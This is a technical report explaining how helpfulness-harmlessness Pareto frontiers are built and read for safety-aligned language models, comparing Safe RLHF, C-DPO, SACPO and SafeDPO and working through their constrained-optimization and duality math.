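# Helpfulness-harmlessness Pareto frontiers for safety-aligned language models: how they are built and read

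## The training problem and the methods being compared

A helpfulness-harmlessness Pareto frontier is a set of trained language models, plotted by how helpful and how harmless their answers are, in which moving from one model to the next always improves one quality and worsens the other. Researchers use these plots to compare methods of safety alignment, the part of training that steers a chat model away from harmful answers while trying to keep it useful. Safety alignment usually starts from a model that has already learned from example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model then goes through preference training, where it learns from judgements about which of two answers is better.

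Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) give a small example in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. They drew 2,000 prompts from a safety test set, had five models write five responses to each, and ran every response through two scoring models. One gives a reward, which is higher for more helpful responses, and the other gives a cost, which is higher for more harmful ones. Each row below is one point on a plot with reward on the horizontal axis and minus the cost on the vertical axis, so up and to the right is better.

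| Model | Average reward (helpfulness) | Average cost | Harmlessness (minus cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.78 | 10.63 | −10.63 |
| DPO, trained for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | −12.45 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 9.47 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF, first round) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 11.64 |

One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. Both C-DPO models dominate the SFT model. The DPO model does not, because its answers are slightly more harmful than the SFT model's, and Beaver-v1 does not, because its reward is lower. None of these four models dominates another, so they make up the measured frontier, which comes from actual training runs. The ideal frontier is what perfect optimization would reach.

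Liu and colleagues present C-DPO as an improvement on Beaver-v1, and in one sense it is. If the rule is that average cost must not exceed zero, both models pass, and C-DPO with λ = 0.4 passes with 3.87 more points of reward. But Beaver-v1 has the lowest cost in the table, so C-DPO does not dominate it. Winning under a fixed limit and dominating are different claims. (The two models also grew from different starting points, Llama-2-7B for C-DPO and Alpaca-7B for Beaver-v1.)

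### Why there are two scores

Helpfulness and harmlessness get separate axes because ranking two answers by helpfulness can give the opposite order from ranking them by harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks. The other gives a complete, well-organized answer, which is more helpful but also more harmful. The paper's conference slides (2024) label the two responses "Safe but Helpless" and "Unsafe but Helpful". Annotators who can give only one overall verdict must each decide how much harm a given amount of help is worth, and they may decide differently.

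This only works if helpfulness is judged without regard to harm, as the annotation rules require. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) defines a helpful response as one that addresses the prompt with clear, relevant information of good quality. By that definition, an accurate recipe for methamphetamine is helpful, even though it is also extremely harmful. The definitions therefore create some of the conflict between the two axes, because a bare refusal of such a prompt cannot score well on both.

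Dai and colleagues tested whether annotators agree more when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. Their crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, against 61.65% when they gave a single overall verdict. A model trained in the conventional way on the single verdicts became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Dai and colleagues' own method. The gain in agreement is modest and may not carry over to other datasets. In *BeaverTails*, where annotators also ranked the two qualities separately, agreement was 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness. Those annotators agreed far more often, at 81.68%, on the simple label of safe or unsafe.

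### The PKU-SafeRLHF data

Most of the methods compared here learn from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from Peking University. The full version, described in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels and 166,800 preference comparisons. Llama-family models generated the answers. Several papers on offline methods use a smaller release, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, with about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Each entry has a prompt, two responses, a safety label for each response, a helpfulness preference (which response helps more) and a harmlessness preference (which response is safer).

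Annotators work in two stages. They first check a question-answer pair against a list of harm categories, 14 in the earlier data and 19 in the full version, and label it safe only if it carries no risk in any of them. Then they rank responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Because they judge the answer together with the question, a reply to a dangerous question can count as safe without being a refusal, provided it defuses the risk. BeaverTails, a sibling dataset with the same two stages, also requires that a harmless response always rank above a harmful one, so the harmlessness ranking can never contradict the safety labels.

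The full dataset also contains single overall preferences, so its creators could train with both kinds. They fine-tuned three generations of Alpaca, a family of instruction-following models built on Llama, and measured how often each tuned model beat its own starting point on harmlessness. Separate preferences gave win rates of 86.5%, 94.0% and 92.5%, and single preferences gave 86.1%, 88.6% and 86.8%. Separate preferences therefore did better on the two newer models and about the same on the oldest. However, the training algorithm changed along with the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

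### Reward model and cost model

Preferences come as comparisons, and a plot needs numbers. The reward model r(x, y) reads a prompt x and a response y and returns one number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

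Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. A response that scores two points higher than another has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred. Since the formula uses only differences between rewards, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, and a reward of zero has no special meaning. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescales its helpfulness axis so that the SFT model scores 0 and a model trained with DPO for helpfulness alone scores 10.

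A safety limit needs a zero that does mean something, and this is what the safety labels are for. Dai and colleagues imagine, for every prompt, a borderline response whose cost is exactly zero. They then read the label "unsafe" as a judgement that the response is more harmful than the borderline one, and "safe" as the opposite judgement. Nobody has to write the borderline response; its cost is all that the formula needs. The loss for one pair of responses is

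−log σ(c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_w · c(x, y_w)) − log σ(s_l · c(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the *more harmful* response of the pair, y_l the less harmful one, and s is +1 for a response with the label unsafe and −1 for one with the label safe. The first term puts responses in order. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues also tried the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, without the comparisons, and found that harmlessness improved much less.

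The zero point is still an estimate. The cost model that Dai and colleagues built for evaluation puts 85.83% of test responses on the correct side of zero. It orders 70.44% of pairs as the annotators did, compared with 73.95% for the matching reward model.

### The constrained objective

With these two scores, most of the methods work on the same problem:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ C.

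Here π is the model being trained, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, and E is the average over prompts and π's responses to them. The reference model π_ref is the fine-tuned model from which preference training starts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over π's responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as π moves away from π_ref. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The cost threshold C is the highest average cost that the trained model may have.

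Dai and colleagues start from a stricter constraint, c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the model can produce. They replace this hard constraint with the average one because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that all possible responses are safe.

A model can meet the limit on average while many of its responses are unsafe. Suppose it answers half of its prompts at a cost of −10 and the other half at a cost of +8. Its average cost is −1, which satisfies C = 0, but half of its answers are unsafe. C-DPO with λ = 0.4, from the opening table, may be similar. Its average cost is −0.58, and Liu and colleagues report a spread of ±16.70 around that average. Unless the distribution is very lopsided, a large share of its responses score as unsafe even though the model meets the limit. A lower C leaves a margin for such cases, and Dai and colleagues lowered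 it from 0 in their first round of training to −3 in the second and third.

Kim and colleagues return to the hard constraint. They show that its ideal solution is the reference model with all unsafe responses removed and the safe ones reweighted by exp(r/β). This requires the reference model to give safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt, which they consider a mild assumption because a refusal is always possible. Under a hard constraint, no number of very safe refusals can offset one harmful answer. There is also no C to vary, so for a given β the method targets a single point rather than a curve. The safety guarantee applies only to the ideal solution, and the network they trained gave safe responses about 97% of the time, as judged by the cost model.

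### PPO-Lagrangian

Safe RLHF solves the average-cost problem with PPO-Lagrangian. The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a penalty, so the model maximizes reward minus λ times cost. The dual variable λ rises while average cost is above C and falls when it is below. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. At each step the current model writes new responses, the reward and cost models score them, and PPO makes the responses that score well more likely. PPO clips its objective so that a single update gains nothing from changing a token's probability beyond a set range, which in Safe RLHF is 10% either way. The method is online, meaning that the model always learns from responses it currently writes. Training is complex because, besides the policy, the reference, the reward model and the cost model, it involves critics, which are networks that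 estimate how well a half-finished response will score. Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, collecting new preferences and new adversarial prompts between rounds, and released the results as Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

### DPO and the methods built on it

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no fresh samples and no separate reward model. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, set out the derivation. Without a constraint, the KL-penalized problem has an exact solution,

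π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). In the Bradley-Terry formula only the difference between two rewards counts, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. The loss that remains contains nothing but the two language models:

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

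this time with y_w as the preferred response. Minimizing it is ordinary supervised training on a fixed file of comparisons, and this makes DPO an offline method. It is cheaper and steadier than PPO, but the model gets no feedback on the responses that it has come to write since training began.

DPO in this form uses a single preference and no constraint. For any fixed λ, though, the same derivation works with r − λc in place of r and gives π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r − λc)/β). Several offline methods train toward this solution in different ways.

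Liu and colleagues' method, constrained DPO (C-DPO), relabels the data. It scores both responses of each pair with r − λc, draws new preferences from those scores, runs DPO on them, then adjusts λ and repeats the process. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, object that this requires training a language model again for every new λ. They compute the right λ beforehand from scored responses of the reference model (128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts in their experiment) and then train once. One version of their method, MoCAN, uses a reward model and a cost model. The other, PeCAN, instead first trains one model with DPO for helpfulness and another for safety, then computes the scores from those two models' probabilities.

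SACPO, a method from Wachi and colleagues, reaches π_λ in two stages. It first applies DPO to the helpfulness preferences. It then applies DPO to the harmlessness preferences, with the first-stage model as the new reference and β/λ as the new coefficient. This works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. A variant, P-SACPO, averages the weights of the first-stage model and a very cautious second-stage model in a ratio q.

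SafeDPO, from Kim and colleagues, pursues the hard constraint by editing the preference data. It keeps a pair unchanged if the more helpful response is safe, swaps the two responses if only the less helpful one is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. It then runs ordinary DPO on the edited data, with an optional margin Δ that widens the gap between safe and unsafe responses.

| Method | Year | Training | Models needed besides policy and reference | Setting to sweep |
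|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 2023 | online | reward model, cost model, critics | C, or λ if held fixed |
| C-DPO | 2024 | offline | reward model, cost model | λ or C |
| MoCAN | 2024 | offline | reward model, cost model | safety margin b, which determines λ |
| PeCAN | 2024 | offline | one helpfulness-trained and one safety-trained model | safety margin b, which determines λ |
| SACPO | 2024 | offline | none; the first-stage model becomes the reference | β/λ, or q in P-SACPO |
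| SafeDPO | 2026 | offline | none, but it needs safety labels | Δ |

### Notation

Each group writes the problem in its own way, and the signs are easy to get wrong. From here on, r is reward, c is cost with positive values unsafe, harmlessness is −c, and the constraint always reads E[c] ≤ C. The originals translate as follows:

- Dai and colleagues require E[c] + d ≤ 0, so C = −d. They also train models with a fixed weight on cost, which they call ν and which plays the part of λ.
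- Liu and colleagues write C_limit for C.
- Wachi and colleagues use a safety score g, for which higher is safer, and require its average to be at least b. With g = −c this gives C = −b.
- Huang and colleagues also flip the sign of cost, but their b is a margin over the reference model. If the reference has an average cost of 3 and b is 5, then C = −2.

Huang and colleagues chose a margin because PeCAN learns only from comparisons, which determine differences in cost but not its absolute level. Without safety labels, the method has no zero point from which to set an absolute limit, so it can only require the new model to be safer than the old one by a given amount.

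Safe RLHF and MoCAN both ran with a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, but the pull toward the reference model is equally strong in the two only when λ equals 1. Safe RLHF subtracts half of the KL penalty from the reward, adds the other half to the cost, and then divides the whole objective by 1 + λ. Leaving PPO's clipping aside, the penalty's coefficient relative to r − λc is therefore β(1 + λ)/2 rather than β, so it grows with λ.

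## What the ideal frontier looks like and what its slope means

A short calculation gives the shape and slope of the ideal frontier, the one that perfect optimization would reach. The slope is the helpfulness lost per unit of safety gained when helpfulness is measured as the reward minus the KL penalty. Most plots show the reward alone, which gives a different slope.

### The best policy for a fixed λ

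With λ fixed, the task is to maximize E[r − λc] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The solution, toward which several of the offline methods train, is

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) is the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the reference model's responses to x. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and substitute it into the KL divergence between an arbitrary policy π and π_λ. For each prompt, the result is

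E_π[r − λc] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z_λ(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The left side is the objective. On the right, π appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies agree, so π_λ is the unique best policy.

The formula shows how strongly λ penalizes cost. If two responses have equal rewards and equal probabilities under the reference model, but one has a cost one point higher, the higher-cost response is less likely than the other under π_λ by a factor of exp(λ/β). With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000.

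### λ as the price of a stricter threshold

A policy's penalized value is E[r] − β · KL, and V(C) is the highest penalized value that any policy with an average cost of at most C can reach. The ideal frontier of the constrained problem is the curve of V(C) against C.

This curve is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly as the threshold loosens. To prove this, we can combine the best policies for two thresholds, C₁ and C₂, using the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q on each request. The combination's average reward and average cost are the averages of the two policies' values, weighted by q and 1 − q. Its KL divergence from the reference model is no larger than the same weighted average of their divergences, because KL is a convex function of the policy. The combination therefore meets the threshold qC₁ + (1 − q)C₂ with a penalized value of at least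 qV(C₁) + (1 − q)V(C₂), and the best policy for that threshold does at least as well.

The link between V(C) and λ is duality. For any λ ≥ 0, define the dual function

D(λ) = β · E_x[log Z_λ(x)] + λC,

which is the best score when a policy may break the threshold but pays λ for every point of excess cost (and earns λ for every point to spare). A policy that respects the threshold loses nothing under these rules, so D(λ) is never below V(C). Strong duality is the statement that the smallest of these upper bounds equals V(C) exactly. In that case the duality gap is zero, and the λ that gives the smallest bound is the optimal one, λ*. The closed form for D comes from Huang and colleagues, whose one-shot method relies on it to find λ*.

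Strong duality relies on Slater's condition, which requires that some policy have an average cost strictly below C. Wachi and colleagues consider this easy to meet in practice, because a model that ignores usefulness can always refuse. The condition fails if C is the lowest average cost that any policy can reach, and then there may be no finite λ that is large enough.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved the general result in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, for agents that act over many steps, given bounded rewards and Slater's condition. The result is less obvious for these agents because total reward is not a concave function of the agent's choice probabilities. The proof instead describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. In those terms, a mixture of two policies is again a policy and every average is linear, so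 the coin argument still works. A language model that receives one score for a complete response is a simpler case, since its response probabilities can be mixed directly.

Strong duality also gives the slope. Suppose that π_λ has an average cost of exactly C. Then for any other threshold C′,

V(C′) ≤ V(C) + λ(C′ − C).

A straight line with slope λ touches the curve at C and lies on or above it everywhere else. If the threshold C drops by a small amount δ, the best penalized value drops by about λδ, so λ is the number of points of penalized value lost per point of average cost removed. When C is so loose that the best unconstrained policy already meets it, λ is zero.

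Wachi and colleagues show that if some policy stays below the threshold by a margin ξ, then λ* is at most the difference in penalized value between the best policy and that policy, divided by ξ. For example, if blanket refusal is 5 points below the threshold and its penalized value is 10 points lower than the best policy's, λ* is at most 2.

The same λ applies to every prompt, even though some prompts invite far more harm than others, because the threshold limits harm averaged over prompts. If removing a unit of harm sacrificed less helpfulness on one prompt than on another, a policy could be stricter on the first and looser on the second, gaining helpfulness at the same average harm. At the optimum, the helpfulness lost per unit of harm removed is therefore the same on every prompt.

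### The slope of raw reward

Published plots usually put the average reward E[r] on one axis, without the KL penalty. To find the slope of that curve, raise λ slightly while holding β fixed. The logarithm of π_λ(y|x) changes at the rate −(c(x, y) − average cost for x)/β, so responses with above-average cost lose probability and the others gain it. The two averages then change at the rates

dE[c]/dλ = −Var(c)/β and dE[r]/dλ = −Cov(r, c)/β.

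Here the variance and the covariance are taken over the current policy's responses to one prompt and then averaged over prompts. The formula for cost appears in Huang and colleagues' analysis as the second derivative of the dual function, and the formula for reward follows in the same way. Dividing one by the other gives the slope of the plotted curve:

dE[r]/dE[c] = Cov(r, c)/Var(c).

This is the slope of an ordinary regression of reward on cost among the responses that the model currently gives. It is not λ. The two are related by

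Cov(r, c)/Var(c) = λ + β · dKL/dE[c],

so they agree only where a small change in cost leaves the distance from the reference model unchanged. If lowering the cost also brings the model back toward the reference, the raw slope is steeper than λ, because part of the lost reward comes back as a smaller KL penalty. If lowering the cost pushes the model further from the reference, the raw slope is shallower than λ.

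An example invented for this report shows the difference. A prompt has three possible responses: a refusal with reward 0 and cost −1, a careful answer with reward 1 and cost −0.5, and a full answer with reward 2 and cost 1. The reference model gives each response with probability 1/3, and β = 1. At λ = 0 the weights are e⁰, e¹ and e², which give probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. At λ = 1 the weights are e¹, e^1.5 and e¹, so the careful answer is the most likely.

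| λ (slope of penalized value) | Average reward | Average cost | KL | Penalized value | Slope of raw reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.23 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.64 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.14 |

By definition, λ is the net loss per point of cost removed, counting both reward and the KL penalty, whereas the slope of the plotted curve counts only reward. At λ = 0, the slope is 0.81, so reducing cost slightly loses 0.81 points of reward per point of cost. But it also moves the model closer to the reference, and to first order the smaller KL penalty offsets the entire loss. By λ = 2, reducing cost further moves the model away from the reference, so the KL penalty grows and the slope of 1.14 understates the net loss of 2.

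The choice of β also affects the height of the curve. Without a KL penalty, the best possible rewards at the three costs in the table would be higher, at 1.64, 1.18 and 0.72. A perfectly executed λ sweep at fixed β therefore maximizes the penalized value, but generally doesn't reach the highest possible reward at each cost.

The covariance can also be negative. If the full answer in the example had a reward of 0, as a harmful and useless answer might, the average reward would be 0.58 and the average cost −0.29 at λ = 0. At λ = 1 the reward would be 0.59 and the cost −0.61, so the safer model would also be more helpful. As λ increases, the reward rises until the average cost reaches −0.5, the cost of the careful answer, and then falls. There is no trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness while the reward is rising, and the points on that stretch are not on the frontier of the raw plot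 because safer points dominate them. V(C), the best penalized value, never falls as C rises, because a looser threshold allows every policy that a stricter one allows.

The slope depends only on how reward and cost vary together among responses to the same prompt, because training cannot move probability from one prompt to another. A scatter plot of reward against cost for all responses to all prompts also includes differences between prompts, so its covariance can be misleading. If dangerous prompts get answers with high cost and low reward while ordinary prompts get the opposite, the pooled correlation may be negative even though the more helpful answers to each prompt are the more harmful ones.

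### When a sweep over λ finds the whole frontier

For the KL-penalized problem with an unrestricted policy, sweeping λ in principle traces the same curve as sweeping the cost threshold C. Each λ has exactly one best policy. If responses to at least some prompts differ in cost, that policy's average cost falls continuously as λ rises from zero, toward the lowest level that the reference model's responses allow. Every threshold in that range therefore has its own λ.

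The points need not be evenly spaced, however. As λ rises, average cost falls at the rate Var(c)/β, which changes along the curve. In the example with the careful answer, raising λ from 0 to 4 in steps of 1 lowers the cost by 0.68, 0.41, 0.15 and 0.07. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explain the same problem geometrically for general optimization. The weight corresponds to the slope of the frontier, so evenly spread points on the frontier often need very uneven weights.

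Without the KL penalty, maximizing r − λc often fails to solve the constrained problem, even when λ is optimal. The constrained problem may require a policy that chooses at random, whereas a problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistaken belief that knowing the optimal λ is enough.

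Csaba Szepesvári's post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) contains a two-state example. In the left state an agent can stay, with reward 0 and cost 0, or move right, with reward 1 and cost 1. In the right state it can only stay, with reward 1 and cost −1. Only the first step counts, and the average cost must not exceed zero. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4. If it always moves, its average cost is 0.5, which is too high. If it always stays, its average cost is −0.25, which is within the limit, but it earns only 0.25 on average. The best policy moves from the left state with probability 1/3, which earns an average reward of 0.5 at an average cost of zero.

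No fixed weight singles out this policy. In the left state, moving is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0, so the agent should always move when λ < 1 and always stay when λ > 1. At the optimal value of λ, which is 1, all policies tie, including the two extremes. On the plot, the frontier between the extremes is a straight line with slope 1, and a sweep over λ jumps from one end to the other. Strong duality holds throughout, so *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) rules out a lack of convexity as the cause. The duality gap concerns the best objective value, which does not determine which of the many tied policies an algorithm should return.

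Algorithms that adjust λ during training can suffer from the same ties. In the example, a slightly low λ produces an agent that always moves, the excess cost pushes λ up, and the agent then always stays. Moskovitz and colleagues saw similar alternation in a simulated walker with a height limit. It switched between walking normally and lying on the ground within a single training run, although the average over several runs looked stable. The usual guarantee covers the average behavior over training, not the final policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes that methods that repeatedly solve the problem for the current λ may never produce the random policy that the constraint requires if each solution is deterministic. Thresholds near the extremes are an exception, because one of the two scores dominates there and a deterministic policy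 comes close to the optimum.

Wachi and colleagues repeat the warning against fixing λ for language models, even though their objective includes a KL penalty. The strict form of the fallacy doesn't apply to that objective because the penalty breaks every tie, as their own formula for the best policy at λ* confirms. Fixing λ still calls for caution, because a guessed value gives a policy on the frontier but seldom one at the intended threshold.

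If a KL penalty is weak, the frontier can still appear to jump. In the two-state example, with a KL penalty and a uniform reference model, the agent moves with probability σ((1 − λ)/β). With β = 0.1, this probability falls from 90% to 10% as λ rises from 0.78 to 1.22. With β = 0.01, the same drop occurs between 0.98 and 1.02. Values of λ in this range do produce the middle of the frontier, but a sweep in steps of 0.1 would hit at most one point there.

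*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a sweep that in practice skipped the middle of the trade-off. Simulated agents had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and the weight on the lava penalty took nine values from 0 to 1. When the training code added the weighted penalty to the reward before normalizing, the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, already brought lava visits close to their minimum. Normalizing each score separately and then weighting it gave higher success rates and, when a battery penalty was also active, a more gradual response to the lava weight. The task is far from language modeling, and the cause was the normalization rather than a tie between policies, but the result shows that the weight in a configuration file may not correspond to the λ in the theory.

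### Dents in the attainable set

The coin argument assumes that a random mixture of two policies is itself an available policy. This may be false for a single neural network. If one network answers fully and another refuses, there may be no setting of a single network's weights that reproduces a random choice between their answers. Averaging the two networks' weights is a different operation and isn't guaranteed to reproduce that choice either. If training can only reach a limited set of policies, the frontier of that set may have dents, which are stretches that lie below the straight line between their two ends.

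Fixed weights cannot find points inside a dent in the frontier. On a plot of reward against cost, maximizing r − λc means sliding a line of slope λ upward until it last touches the attainable set. Over a dent, the line rests on the edges and never reaches the points between them, whatever its slope. Das and Dennis call a frontier without dents *convex*, because they minimize both objectives. On a plot where up and to the right is better, such a frontier bulges outward. A sweep over C can in principle find the points inside a dent, since "the best available policy with cost at most C" is well defined there too. But a method that enforces C through λ, as PPO-Lagrangian does, has the same problem as fixed weights.

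Paternain and colleagues bounded the loss from solving the problem through λ when the network cannot represent every policy. They assume that for every policy, some setting of the network gives action probabilities that differ from that policy's by at most ε in total, in every state. The loss is then at most proportional to ε, with a factor that grows with λ and the size of the rewards. They also tested this on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. Coarser policies, which had to treat neighboring squares alike, had larger duality gaps, and with the coarsest the agent learned no successful route. The bound guarantees a small loss only if ε is small. For a language model, ε would have to cover entire responses to every prompt, and nobody has measured it. Imperfect optimization can add to the loss, so their convergence result includes a separate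 term for how far the learning algorithm falls short of the best policy for each λ.

Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, address this limitation in language models. They train one expert model per objective, freeze the experts, and use a small gating network to set how much each expert contributes at each layer. Because training the gates on a weighted sum would miss points in any dents in the frontier, they use an evolutionary algorithm that compares candidates on all objectives at once. They report improvements of about 20% over other controllable methods on a measure that penalizes the worst shortfall on any objective. Their argument is about what a fixed set of experts can produce, so it does not conflict with the concavity of V(C), which assumes an unrestricted policy.

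They also observe that safe and risky prompts have different frontiers, so one fixed merging coefficient cannot be right for both. A common λ is optimal across prompts because it sets only the rate at which helpfulness trades off against harmlessness, and the policy can respond to that rate differently on each prompt. A merging coefficient instead fixes the mix of models for every prompt.

### Choosing at random between two models

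Randomly choosing between two models for each request fills both flat stretches and dents in the frontier. Each request goes to model A with probability q and to model B otherwise. The combination's average reward is q times A's average plus 1 − q times B's, and its average cost is weighted the same way. Varying q from 0 to 1 therefore produces every point on the straight line between A and B. This needs no further training, but both models must be available.

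The line is a useful baseline for judging a newly trained model. In Liu and colleagues' results, randomly sending about 41% of requests to the model trained with DPO for helpfulness and the rest to C-DPO with λ = 1 would match the average cost of C-DPO with λ = 0.4 and give an average reward of 4.22 (this report's calculation). C-DPO with λ = 0.4 scores only 0.04 points higher, which is too small a difference to draw a conclusion from.

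The mixture would not be a sensible product, because it would send two requests in five to a model whose answers are, on average, well into the unsafe range. But since mixing can produce an intermediate point on the plot, such a point is weak evidence of a good method.

Randomly mixing two policies can even beat a perfectly trained model on the raw plot. In the three-response example, we can replace the careful answer with a clumsy one that has reward 0 and cost 0. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the best policy for λ = 0 has an average reward of 1.57 and a cost of 0.68, and the best policy for λ = 2 has a reward of 0.21 and a cost of −0.68. The best policy for λ = 1 has a reward of 0.84 at a cost of zero. Flipping a fair coin to choose between the λ = 0 and λ = 2 policies also gives a cost of zero, but a reward of 0.89. The λ = 1 policy still has the higher penalized value, 0.76 compared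 with 0.75, because the mixture is further from the reference model. The plot leaves out the KL term, so it shows a dent where the constrained problem has none. A dent in a published curve therefore doesn't prove that the optimizer failed.

The straight-line rule holds for any axis that is an average over requests, such as mean reward, mean cost, harmless ratio, refusal rate or win rate against a fixed opponent. It does not hold for medians, or for ratios whose denominator differs between models, such as the share of safe answers among non-refusals.

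Worst-case measures also break the rule, and duality can fail along with it. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a problem in which the agent knows one of the environment's probabilities only to within a range and must allow for the worst case. The duality gap is positive but shrinks to zero when the range narrows to a single value. Repeated attacks on a chat model raise a similar difficulty. If 41% of requests go to the more harmful of two models, a user who asks the same dangerous question ten times has a greater than 99% chance of reaching that model at least once, even though the average harm per request still lies on the straight line.

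## Tracing a curve by fixing the weight on cost

The most direct way to draw a measured frontier is to train the same model several times, each time with a different fixed weight on cost:

1. Choose a grid of values for λ, for example 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.
2. For each value, train one model to maximize r − λc, keeping the reference model, the KL coefficient β, the data and the amount of training the same.
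3. Let each model answer prompts that played no part in training, and average its scores on each axis. Each model gives one point.
4. Remove every point that another point dominates.

The last step, removing dominated points, can hide training problems and measurement noise. Suppose λ = 1 gives an average reward of 3.0 and an average cost of −2.0, while λ = 1.5 gives 2.8 and −1.8. The second model is worse on both axes, so it drops out. But with perfect training and exact measurement, raising λ can never raise the average cost, so this pair is a sign of incomplete training or noise. Removing dominated points also makes the method look better than it is, because the remaining points were selected partly by luck, and this effect grows with the number of runs. Plotting all the points avoids both problems.

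### The seven weights of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind to test whether adjusting λ during training is better than fixing it. They trained models with reinforcement learning on r − λc, a method they call reward shaping, using λ = 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B, the starting model, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two win rates were the coordinates of each model's point.

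The weights 0.01 and 0.5 favored helpfulness too much, and 5, 10 and 100 favored harmlessness too much. The middle weights, 1 and 2, were more balanced, but Dai and colleagues report that they still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. On the plot, the model trained with an adaptive λ lies beyond the curve for the fixed weights. They attribute this to λ falling once the model meets the safety constraint, which keeps training from optimizing for harmlessness more than necessary.

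This explanation is incomplete, because under strong duality, fixing the weight at the right λ gives the same best policy as the constrained problem. No other policy can dominate that one on average cost and penalized value. The adaptive model's advantage must therefore come from something outside the ideal problem.

One candidate explanation is the coarse grid of λ values. The ideal frontier curves above the straight line between two neighboring points, so a model trained with λ = 1.4 would lie above the line from λ = 1 to λ = 2, but it would not beat either of those models on both axes. If Safe RLHF beats both of them on both axes, as the word "inferior" suggests, the coarse grid cannot be the whole explanation. This is the only candidate that the results give some reason to reject.

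Optimization is a more plausible explanation. PPO runs for a limited time, so the final model depends on all the values λ took during training, not only the last. The adaptive run may have benefited from the way its λ changed. Two runs that Dai and colleagues don't report would test this, one with λ fixed at the adaptive run's final value and one that replays its recorded values of λ.

The runs may also have had different KL penalties. Safe RLHF's effective KL coefficient, β(1 + λ)/2, grows with λ, and the paper gives no KL setting for the fixed-weight runs. If those runs kept the ordinary coefficient of 0.1, the adaptive method's coefficient would be 0.15 at λ = 2 and 5.05, about 50 times theirs, at λ = 100. But the paper describes reward shaping as Safe RLHF with λ fixed and the safety-label terms removed from the cost model, which suggests that the rest of the training code was the same.

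The scale of the training signal raises a similar doubt. Safe RLHF divides its reinforcement learning loss by 1 + λ and adds a supervised loss on Alpaca's instruction data, with a coefficient of 8 in the first round. Without the division, a weight of λ = 100 would make the cost model's signal so large that the supervised loss would have little effect.

The evaluator could contribute too. Training used the reward and cost models, but GPT-4 judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Under its instructions for judging harmlessness, a safe answer should also give helpful information. A model that refuses everything could therefore have a very low cost and still lose some harmlessness comparisons. This would lower the harmlessness win rates most for models trained with the largest weights on cost. Dai and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so noise could also contribute.

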